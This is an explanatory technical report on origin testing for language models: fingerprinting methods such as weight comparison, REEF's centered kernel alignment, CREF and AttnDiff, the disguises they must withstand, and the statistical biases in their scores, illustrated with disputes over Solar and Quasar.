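# Inference-time probing and gradient-based methods for identifying the origin of a language model

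## What an origin test measures

Origin testing checks whether one language model is a modified copy of another. Researchers also call it provenance verification, model fingerprinting or copyright auditing. What a language model learns in training is stored in its weights, a file of up to many billions of numbers. Anyone who has that file can train the model a little further, shrink it, rename it and publish the result as original work. An origin test measures whether the suspect model and its possible ancestor, the source model, share something that two separately trained models would not.

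Origin tests have a practical use because developers do not always disclose which model they started from. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, recount that in 2024 the team behind Llama3-V released the model without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which it came from, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing promoted its Quasar 1.1 438B as a European model. According to the company's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, it made the model from GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had published. Multiverse cut the number of "experts" (parallel sub-networks of which only a few run for any given token) in each layer from 256 to 148 and retrained what was left. Ziniu News' *“欧洲最强”大模型遭群嘲* (2026) reported that the company's social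 media posts omitted the Chinese base model, though its technical blog named it. If the blog had omitted it too, outsiders would have needed a test to identify the base model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models have already spread widely across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

An origin test has to examine a model's weights, or what the weights compute, because other evidence is unreliable. Cisco, a networking company that has released an open-source tool for origin testing, notes that a developer can write "trained from scratch" on a model's description page without anyone checking. The configuration file that comes with a model is little more reliable. It gives the architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers, but models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same building blocks.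 A shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces, does not prove a shared origin either, since StableLM and Pythia use the same one and have no weights in common.

### What counts as derived

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a suspect model as derived from a source if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters", and consequently its behaviour. The definition covers exact copies, stolen copies, and copies that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision). It excludes models that borrow only an architecture. Sung Hoon Kim, chief executive of the South Korean company Upstage, made the same distinction in January 2026 when defending one of the company's models. According to Digital Today, he argued that a developer may borrow architectural ideas or a style of inference code and still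 claim to have trained from scratch, but may not reuse another model's trained weights.

"Substantial" has no numerical threshold. This hardly matters for a fine-tuned copy, since nearly every weight starts from the source's value. It matters more for cases such as a small model trained to imitate a large one's answers, where it is arguable whether the small model inherited any parameters.

Showing that one model was derived from another also doesn't prove wrongdoing. Many licences permit derived models, and Multiverse disclosed on its blog that it had built one. A similarity score usually can't show which model was derived from the other, because if A resembles B, then B resembles A. An auditor needs release dates or training records to tell which came first.

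### A network small enough to check by hand

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that compute new vectors from the old ones. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

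Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a high loss. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers, computing how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. Developers use these rates, called weight gradients, to adjust the weights, but an auditor can compute them without changing the weights.

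Two weights are enough to see all of this. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = w₁ · x  
y = w₂ · h

With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives h = w₁x = 6 and y = w₂h = 3. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 1)², the loss is 2. The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − 1 = 2. Since y = w₂h, the gradient for w₂ is 2 × 6 = 12. The derivative of the loss with respect to h is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and since h = w₁x, the gradient for w₁ is 1 × 2 = 2.

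The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, and here it is w₁ · w₂ = 1.5. Computing it requires no target or loss. In a real model, the input and output are vectors, so the gradient becomes a matrix called the Jacobian.

Now double w₁ to 6 and halve w₂ to 0.25.

| Quantity | Original (3 and 0.5) | Rescaled (6 and 0.25) | Kind of test that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
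| Weights w₁, w₂ | 3, 0.5 | 6, 0.25 | Static |
| Hidden state h | 6 | 12 | Forward |
| Output y | 3 | 3 | Forward |
| Weight gradients for w₁, w₂ | 2, 12 | 1, 24 | Backward |
| Input gradient | 1.5 | 1.5 | Backward |

Both networks return 1.5x for every x, so they look identical to a user, even though one weight has doubled and the other has halved. Someone who wants to disguise a copy can make this change in seconds, without any training.

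The last column follows the classification that Shao and colleagues use. A static method compares stored weights without running the model. A forward method runs both models on the same probe inputs and compares their intermediate values or final outputs. A backward method compares gradients. Shao and colleagues apply these labels only where the auditor can look inside the suspect model, and they classify tests that use only its answers separately. This report counts those tests as forward methods too, because an answer is the end of a forward pass. The table shows that a test's class does not determine whether rescaling defeats it. Rescaling changed hidden states but not outputs, though both come from the forward pass, and it changed one sort of gradient but not the other.

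A test designer can respond by looking for combinations of weights and gradients that rescaling does not change. The product w₁ · w₂ is 1.5 in both versions, and multiplying either weight by its own gradient gives 6 in both. But an independently trained network that ended up with w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 1 also has a product of 1.5, so a test based on that product would report a false match. This problem is unavoidable with two weights. Once the auditor ignores everything that someone disguising a copy could alter, only the function the network computes remains, and anyone may learn the same function independently. Real models have vastly more weights. Origin testing relies on the assumption that they retain plenty of accidental detail from a particular training run, which someone copying the model will not disturb and someone training a separate model will not reproduce.

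Like rescaling, permuting a network's hidden units changes its hidden state but not its output. Permutation requires at least two hidden units. Suppose the incoming weights are 3 and 1 and the outgoing weights are 0.25 and 0.75. For x = 2, the hidden state is (6, 2) and the output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the hidden state to (2, 6) but leaves the output at 3. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would find that the hidden states disagree, although only the order has changed. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, allow both permutation and rescaling. An adversary can reorder the units inside a feed-forward layer, or multiply the weights of a normalization layer by any non-zero constant and divide the matrices that follow by the same constant, without changing the model's answers.

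The choice of probe inputs also matters. At x = 0, every network of this form has a hidden state and output of 0, so any two of them match perfectly. Weight gradients also depend on the target. If the target had been 3, the loss and both weight gradients would have been zero. Because a fingerprint depends on both the model and the probes, it means little unless the auditor also reports the probes.

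### From a measurement to a verdict

Shao and colleagues describe every fingerprinting method as two functions. *Extract* takes the source model and returns its fingerprint, a compressed record of features that should be peculiar to it. *Verify* takes the suspect model and that fingerprint and returns 1 if the suspect yields something similar enough, otherwise 0. For the toy network, extraction might mean recording h for a handful of values of x, and verification might mean computing h for the same values in the suspect and comparing the two lists. A fingerprint in this sense is something the model already has, whereas a watermark is a signal that the developer plants in it before release, and which therefore cannot help with models that are already out. (Usage varies: Xu and colleagues apply "fingerprint" to both.)

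The quantities an auditor can obtain depend on access to the model. With white-box access, the auditor has the suspect's weights and can compute any row of the table above. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read answers, which in the toy case means choosing x and seeing y. The auditor can still estimate an input gradient by querying the model twice with slightly different inputs, but cannot obtain h or the weight gradients. Quasar 438B, the first version of Quasar, is an example of a black-box model. Yang (2026) reported in *西班牙公司推出 Quasar 438B 模型，1M 词元上下文* that Multiverse had kept its weights private and offered the model only through the company's own interface. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box setting, where some limited internal information is available.

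An origin test can make two kinds of error, which Liu and colleagues call false matches and false misses. A false match identifies an independently developed model as a copy, and a false miss fails to identify an actual copy. The corresponding strengths are uniqueness (avoiding false matches) and robustness (avoiding false misses). *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) states that, for uniqueness, an unrelated model should score low even when it has the same architecture as the source. Most tests produce a continuous score, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

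Upstage's Solar Open 100B appears to have been falsely matched to Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. On 1 January 2026, Ko, the chief executive of another company, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage's model was derived from Zhipu's. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters. Deriving the model this way would have broken the rules of a national project that required training from scratch. Upstage held a public verification session the next day and disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

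The accusation relied on a faulty score, the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. A LayerNorm, or normalization layer, has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state, 4,096 in these models. The weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors of positive numbers of similar size always point roughly the same way, so they score high even when one is high where the other is low. For example, (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which falls to −1 if each vector's mean is subtracted first.

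Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a re-analysis from the accuser's side, applied this correction to the real weights. The average similarity between matching layers of Solar and GLM dropped from 0.95 to 0.01. The re-analysis also added comparisons that the original claim had lacked. INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 against its parent with or without the correction. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model, scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM before the correction and 0.02 after it. The uncorrected score therefore could not distinguish a parent model from an unrelated one. The original results had already given reason to doubt the score, because mismatched layers of Solar and GLM (layer 10 against layer 30, for example) scored 0.94 on average, almost as high as matching ones.

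None of this proves that Solar was independent. Normalization weights are a tiny fraction of a model, and an adversary can rescale them. Sionic AI itself concluded that they are not enough to show whether or not one model was derived from another, and Upstage's training records are better evidence on that point than a low correlation. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the affair ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification.

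A score has to be compared with a baseline drawn from many pairs of models whose history is known. Researchers most often summarize a test's performance on these pairs with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false ones as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, including lax ones that no careful auditor would use, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is a stricter and more informative measure for accusations. This is the share of derived pairs that pass when the threshold is set so that only 1% of independent pairs pass.

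The AUC and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate can differ widely. Suppose two of 100 independent pairs score above every derived pair and the other 98 score below all of them. The AUC is 0.98. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only one independent pair above the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than every derived pair's score, and the true-positive rate is zero.

Even a 1% false-match rate is not always low enough. Cisco's tool has a mode that compares one model against stored fingerprints of about 150 base models. If each comparison carried a 1% risk of a false match, an entirely original model would get 1.5 false matches on average. Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. It misclassified four pairs, all of them related pairs in which one model had been drastically altered, for example by shrinking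 a 12-layer network to 4 layers. None of the 56 unrelated pairs produced a false match, but a test with a true false-match rate of 5% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving that result. Error rates may also depend on how auditors choose which models to test. Shao and colleagues note that suspicion often begins with similar performance, functions or parameter counts, and models chosen because they look alike may well score higher than random pairs even when they are unrelated.

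### Static methods as the yardstick

When both sets of weights are available, comparing them directly is the strongest method. HuRef, a static method from 2024, handles permutation by combining weight matrices from the attention and feed-forward layers into terms that reordering leaves unchanged, much as w₁ · w₂ survived rescaling in the toy network. A simpler approach takes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices and compares how it varies from layer to layer in the two models. Shuffling a matrix does not change its standard deviation, though rescaling does. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the spectra of weight matrices (the strengths of the main directions along which each matrix stretches its inputs) and attempts to tell close relatives from distant ones, not only whether two models are related. On the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, both HuRef and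 the standard-deviation method reached an AUC above 0.99, ahead of the forward and backward methods they tried. Their explanation is that the space of possible weights is so large that independent training runs end up far apart in it, whereas running two models on the same inputs may push even unrelated ones towards similar internal patterns. Static methods have trouble when an alteration changes the shape of the network, because the auditor must then decide which weights correspond. Cisco's tool drops any signal it cannot compute, for instance when two models have different numbers of layers. Static methods also require the suspect's weights, which for a model like the first Quasar only its owner has.

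## Comparing hidden states on the same inputs

An auditor who runs both models on the same probe inputs doesn't have to work out which weights correspond, as static methods require. The source's hidden state for each input is paired with the suspect's hidden state for the same input, regardless of the networks' internal structure. The auditor still has to compare the paired states, which may differ in length, scale and the order of their entries even when one model is a copy of the other.

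### Distances and classifiers

The simplest comparison subtracts one network's values from the other's. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepJudge, a toolkit built around this idea. DeepJudge generates extreme test cases from inputs in the source's own data, to magnify the similarities and differences between the two networks. One score is the absolute difference between the outputs of neurons (single hidden units) at the same position in the source and the suspect, averaged over the test cases. Other scores compare whole layers, and two of the six need only the networks' answers. One of those two is the gap between the networks' accuracies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. DeepJudge sets a threshold for each score using networks known to be independent, then reaches a verdict by a vote across the scores.

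Chen and colleagues tested DeepJudge on image and speech data, not on language models. DeepJudge's neuron-by-neuron distance also depends on the order of the units. In the earlier two-unit example, permuting the units would raise each neuron's distance from 0 to 4.

EasyDetector (2024) replaced the subtraction with a linear classifier. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the auditor trains the classifier on the source's hidden states, applies it unchanged to the suspect's, and uses its confidence on the suspect's states as the similarity score. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff, so it will work on another model only if that model stores the same information in the same coordinates.

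Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, ran a similar experiment. They paired questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with both true and false answers. They trained classifiers to tell the true pairings from the false using the layer-18 hidden states of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. They reported accuracy of about 80% on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and about 50%, the rate of guessing, on unrelated models. Their detailed results for the linear classifier are slightly less favourable, at 80% on Llama-2-7B itself, 74–76% on four derived models, and 45–51% on Mistral, Baichuan 2, Qwen 1.5 and InternLM. For the larger Llama-2-13B, a classifier trained at layer 24 scored 84% on the source, 81–82% on derived models and 43–53% on unrelated ones.

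Despite a score near 50%, Mistral may well represent the difference between true and false answers, but in other coordinates. Training starts from random weights, so which coordinate carries which information is largely a matter of chance in each run, and a fine-tuned copy inherits the result. Coordinates also keep much of their meaning from layer to layer, because each transformer layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The classifier trained at layer 18 of Llama-2-7B still scored 70–71% at layer 24 of the derived models and 66–68% at layer 30.

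Relying on coordinates also makes the classifier easy to defeat. Suppose it has learned the weights 1 and −1, so it labels an answer true when the first coordinate exceeds the second. The hidden state (6, 2) gives a score of 4 and the label "true". After an adversary swaps the two units, the same input produces (2, 6), which gives −4 and the label "false". The swap doesn't change the model's own answers, but the auditor's classifier still applies its weights in the old order.

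A change of width also defeats the classifier, because it can no longer run. Llama-2-7B has hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, and a classifier trained on them needs exactly 4,096 inputs. The two Sheared-LLaMA models, which other researchers made by pruning Llama-2-7B (removing parts of it), have hidden states with 2,048 and 2,560 coordinates. An auditor could pad or trim the vectors to fit, but would have no way of knowing which coordinates the pruning had removed.

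### REEF step by step

REEF (for "representation encoding fingerprints"), developed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, also uses hidden states, but without a classifier. It measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another. The method needs no training and has five steps.

1. The auditor runs both models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA.
2. For each sample, the auditor records one hidden state from layer 18 of each model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reproduced the method, used the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole text. The source's 200 vectors become the rows of a matrix X, and the suspect's become the rows of a matrix Y. X and Y have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns.
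3. The auditor computes a Gram matrix for each model, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs i and j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Both Gram matrices are 200 × 200, however wide the models are.
4. The auditor centers each Gram matrix, which has the same effect as subtracting the model's average hidden state from every row before step 3. In symbols, K becomes HKH, where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, m is the number of inputs, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones.
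5. The auditor compares the two centered matrices using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing the hidden states of different networks.

The formula for CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √( HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y) )

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor (m − 1)² cancels, leaving the cosine similarity between the two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a list of 40,000 numbers. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the size of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result always lies between 0 and 1.

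Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product in step 3 with a function that decays as the distance between two hidden states grows. The results were similar, so they kept the dot product, which takes less compute.

### Why permutation and rescaling leave CKA unchanged

CKA depends on a model's hidden states only through the Gram matrix, so a change that leaves the Gram matrix alone cannot affect the score. Permuting the hidden units multiplies X on the right by a permutation matrix P. Every such matrix satisfies PPᵀ = I, because shuffling the columns and then undoing the shuffle changes nothing. The new Gram matrix is therefore

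(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ = K

Multiplying all the hidden states by a positive number c changes the Gram matrix from K to c²K, which multiplies the numerator of CKA by c². In the denominator, HSIC(X, X) is multiplied by c⁴ and its square root by c², so the two factors of c² cancel and CKA stays the same.

Three inputs are enough to check this by hand. In the table below, the disguised copy is the source with its two columns swapped and every value doubled. The other model has only one hidden unit.

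| Input | Source | Disguised copy | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | 0 |

Every column already averages zero, so centering has no effect. The source's Gram matrix has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Its squared entries add up to 10, so its size is √10. The copy's Gram matrix has every entry multiplied by 4, so its size is 4√10. The products of matching entries add up to 40. CKA divides this sum by the product of the two sizes, which is also 40, so CKA is 1.

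The other model's Gram matrix has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its size is 2. The products of matching entries add up to only 2, so CKA is 2/(2√10), or about 0.32. The score is low because inputs 1 and 2 are closest together in the source, with input 3 far from both, whereas in the other model inputs 1 and 2 are at opposite ends with input 3 between them. CKA can compare the two models even though their widths differ.

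Centering matters when the averages are not zero. Adding 5 to every coordinate of the source and 10 to every value of the other model moves all the points without changing their arrangement. The similarity of the two Gram matrices stays at 0.32 with centering but rises to 0.97 without it. The uncentered score has the same fault as the LayerNorm comparison in the Solar dispute.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues say their theorem covers "column-wise scaling", but their proof multiplies the whole matrix by a single number. If an adversary doubled only the first coordinate of the source, CKA between the original and the altered version would fall to 0.91. This is less of a weakness in a transformer than in a toy network, because the hidden state REEF uses then passes through a normalization layer, which divides it by its overall size. Stretching one coordinate would therefore generally change the model's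 answers as well.

In separate tests, Zhang, Liu and colleagues permuted Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B and rescaled them by a factor of 0.8. CKA was 1.0000 every time, as expected from the algebra. Rescaling did not affect the cosine similarity between the weights, but permutation reduced it to 0. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* repeated the permutation test at 16-bit precision, where rounding could have changed the result, and REEF's scores remained stable.

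The identity PPᵀ = I holds for every rotation as well as every permutation, so CKA ignores the choice of coordinates altogether. The linear classifier told Mistral apart from a copy of Llama because their coordinates differed, but REEF discards that difference along with the adversary's shuffling. It can therefore separate independent models only if they arrange the same inputs differently, which the algebra does not guarantee.

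### REEF's original results

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that independent models arranged the inputs differently in their tests. They compared Llama-2-7B with models derived from it, including its chat version, Code Llama and a copy quantized to 4 bits, and with unrelated models such as Qwen-1.5-7B, Baichuan-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They computed CKA between the layers of Llama-2-7B and those of each suspect, using both matching and mismatched layers. The average was 0.9585 for derived models and 0.2361 for unrelated ones. They used layer 18, where the figures were 0.9973 and 0.2223, for the rest of their experiments.

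A shared architecture was not enough to produce a high similarity score. OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber follow the Llama design, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data, and both had low similarity to Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B, a later model from the developer of Llama-2-7B, also had low similarity to it.

The high average for derived models includes mismatched layers, so a derived model's layer 10 can closely resemble the source's layer 25. This suggests that a high score reflects something common to much of the network, and that an auditor shouldn't read it as evidence about what layer 18 in particular computes. Similarity between mismatched layers discredited the LayerNorm score in the Solar dispute, but REEF gave unrelated models low scores, so it isn't discredited in the same way.

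The gap between derived and unrelated models depended on the probe inputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried four other datasets and found a gap of about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They also varied the number of samples from 10 to 1,000. Most scores settled after 200 to 300 samples, and those for unrelated models started higher and fell. They recommended TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap, so their headline result comes from a favourable choice of probes and a small set of models, nearly all compared with Llama-2-7B. Later replications found much higher scores for unrelated models, partly because CKA is biased upward when hidden states have far more coordinates than there are probes. Derived models can also score lower than the original results suggest. For example, *Beyond QA Matching* reported 0.816 for Qwen2.5-7B against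 its own instruction-tuned version.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also considered an adversary who knows about REEF and trains the copy to evade it. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, with a penalty for resembling the original. Similarity did not fall when they combined the penalty with an ordinary training objective, even at the heaviest weighting they tried. Training on the penalty alone reduced similarity, but the model then answered every prompt with strings such as "and and and". They concluded that malicious developers cannot evade REEF by fine-tuning.

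The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. The penalty measured CKA between the two models' logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, whereas REEF compares hidden states from the middle of the network. A useful copy has to give sensible next-token scores, so a penalty on those scores is bound to conflict with usefulness. The experiment did not try penalizing similarity at layer 18 directly and leaving the later layers free to compensate, which would be a better strategy for an adversary.

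### Measuring something else with the same score

CKA accepts any matrix with one row per probe, so a designer can change what the rows contain without changing the rest of the method. CREF and AttnDiff, both from 2026, take this approach.

CREF ("concept response fingerprints") replaces the full hidden state with a few numbers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which has the same lead author, explains that the method constructs "concept directions" in the space of hidden states and records how strongly a model responds along each one. Hidden states vary along a concept direction with some aspect of meaning, such as whether a statement is true. Each input produces one number per direction, so models of different widths produce records of the same length.

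CREF's main measured advantage is size. REEF's fingerprint of Llama-2-7B holds 200 vectors of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 3.3 million bytes. CREF's takes up about 8,000 bytes, and it stayed that size for every model in the comparison, up to one with about a trillion parameters. That would help an auditor who keeps fingerprints of thousands of models, although REEF's could be smaller too, since its score can be computed from the 200 × 200 Gram matrix alone. CREF's scores were also stable when the researchers permuted the models' units. It is harder to judge whether the smaller fingerprint is as distinctive. Independently trained models probably all represent concepts such as truth and toxicity, so a fingerprint limited to those concepts could discard some of the accidental detail that identifies a particular training run.

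AttnDiff measures attention instead of hidden states. Attention is the step in which a transformer layer passes information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each. For a text of N tokens, every head produces an N × N matrix of weights.

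Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, measure how attention weights change when changing one word reverses a prompt's meaning, rather than comparing these matrices directly. In one pair of prompts, parallel lines "never" intersect and then "always" intersect; in another, vaccines are "effective" and then "ineffective". The 60 pairs cover code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety, with ten pairs for each. For each pair, the method subtracts the original attention matrix from the altered one, head by head. If the two prompts have different numbers of tokens, it first averages neighbouring entries to bring both matrices to the smaller size.

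The method then summarizes each difference by its three largest singular values, which measure the strengths of the main patterns in a matrix. In a two-token prompt, for example, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) for both the original and the altered prompt. Suppose the second token's row is (0.7, 0.3) for the original and (0.4, 0.6) for the altered prompt. The difference then has rows (0, 0) and (−0.3, 0.3), and its singular values are √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42, and 0. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so three values per head give 3,072 numbers for each pair of prompts. Stacking the 60 pairs produces a 60 × 3,072 matrix, and CKA compares it with the suspect's matrix, which can have a different number of columns if the suspect has fewer layers or heads.

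Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as their length and grammar, and leaves the response to the changed word. To test whether this helps, Zhang, Xu and colleagues also computed fingerprints from the original prompts alone. Across 11 models derived from Llama-2-7B, the average CKA was 0.88 without subtraction and 0.99 with it. Most of the gain came from two heavily retrained models, Code Llama and Llemma, which rose from 0.51 and 0.29 to about 0.99. Across eight unrelated models, the average fell from 0.37 to 0.16. With subtraction, no derived model in this small group scored below 0.98 and no unrelated model scored above 0.23.

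Zhang, Xu and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain why derived models score so close to 1. If an alteration changes the centered Gram matrix by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 10% change lowers it by no more than 0.02. For Llemma, ε was about 0.18, which gives a maximum fall of 0.063, and CKA actually fell by 0.014. The bound applies to any method that uses CKA, including REEF. Scores as close as 0.98 and 0.999 can therefore reflect quite different amounts of change, and an auditor shouldn't treat the distance from 1 as a measure of how much someone altered a model.

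In a larger test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones. Neither method separated the two groups perfectly: AttnDiff's AUC was 0.9883 and REEF's was 0.9867. Of the 1,188 possible pairs of a derived and an unrelated model, AttnDiff ranked about 14 in the wrong order and REEF about 16, a difference too small to favour either. Their version of REEF also averaged CKA over all layers instead of using layer 18, so they did not quite test the original method.

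The error rates depended heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff flagged all 36 derived models but also eight of the 33 unrelated ones. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight derived ones. An auditor who set the threshold using the group of 19 models could have chosen either value, because any threshold between 0.23 and 0.98 would have classified that group perfectly. The method's settings also came from tests on models like these. Using only the largest singular value raised the average score for unrelated models from 0.16 to 0.27, and shortening the prompts from about 30 words to 10 raised it to 0.34.

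AttnDiff needs only 120 forward passes for 60 pairs of prompts, which takes about five minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one high-end consumer graphics card. An auditor can therefore easily replace the probes if an adversary has seen them. To test whether new probes would still work, Zhang, Xu and colleagues took a Japanese model derived from Google's Gemma-2-2B and trained it to shrink its attention differences on 12 leaked pairs. CKA fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on those pairs but remained at 0.99 on 60 new ones.

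The attack was not severe, though. It lasted only 96 training steps, and it reduced the size of the attention differences, which has little effect on CKA. If the training had halved every difference, the singular values would also have halved and the score would not have changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack did not target CKA directly, and an adversary who did target it might do better on new prompts as well.

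## Whether similar hidden states show a shared origin

Treating a high CKA score as evidence of shared origin requires two assumptions. The first is that the score measures similarity correctly, so hidden states with nothing in common score low. The second is that hidden states with such high similarity arise only when the models share an origin. In October 2026, Haiyong Tang and colleagues tested both assumptions in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, and neither held up well.

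### What CKA gives for random data

Tang and colleagues filled two matrices with independent random numbers to represent 200 hidden states from each of two models, with 8,192 coordinates per state. The CKA between the matrices was 0.976, even though they were unrelated.

The diagonals of the Gram matrices cause this. A diagonal entry is the dot product of a hidden state with itself, a sum of d squares, where d is the number of coordinates. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the sum is about d. Any other entry is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a value of roughly √d in size. For d = 8,192, the diagonal entries are about 8,192 and the others about 90. Both Gram matrices therefore have nearly the same large value along the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so CKA, which is the cosine similarity between them, is high.

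A short calculation reproduces the score. With n probes, the products of matching diagonal entries add up to about n·d². The products of the other entries are as often negative as positive, so they roughly cancel. The squared size of each matrix is n·d² from the diagonal plus about n²·d from everything else. Hence

CKA ≈ n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n)

which gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. The chance score depends only on the ratio of coordinates to probes. More probes reduce it, but it would take about 156,000 of them to bring it down to 0.05.

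Researchers who use CKA for other purposes already knew about this bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as a particular problem in neuroscience, where experimenters can show an animal only a limited number of stimuli. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to hidden states raised their CKA, although noise should make two sets of measurements less alike.

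The usual correction, called debiased CKA, keeps the formula for CKA but replaces HSIC with an estimate that ignores the diagonal:

HSICᵤ = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones. The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms replace ordinary centering, which would put non-zero values back on the diagonal. Debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated data. It was 0.001 on the random matrices.

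Debiased CKA can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that it can be arbitrarily small, even for perfectly matching systems, when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This matters less for an origin test, since an auditor with white-box access can read every coordinate.

Real hidden states should suffer less from the upward bias than random numbers do. The calculation above assumed that the data vary equally in all d directions, whereas a language model's hidden states tend to vary mostly along a few. The same reasoning then gives r/(r + n), where r is an effective number of directions:

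r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance along one of the data's principal directions. If all 8,192 variances are equal, r is 8,192. If 20 directions share all the variance equally, r is 20, and the chance score with 200 probes is 20/220, or about 0.09.

REEF's original results are consistent with a small r. Random data with 4,096 coordinates, as many as Llama-2-7B has, would score about 0.95 on 200 probes, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues found an average score of 0.22 for unrelated models at layer 18. Even if that score were entirely due to chance, r would be only about 57.

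Tang and colleagues measured the bias by running REEF with its usual settings on 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions from seven families. Debiasing lowered the average similarity from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for the seven related pairs. The correction is worth making because it takes no extra effort and slightly widens the gap between related and unrelated pairs, but it removes only about a tenth of the similarity between unrelated models.

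### Why independent models resemble one another

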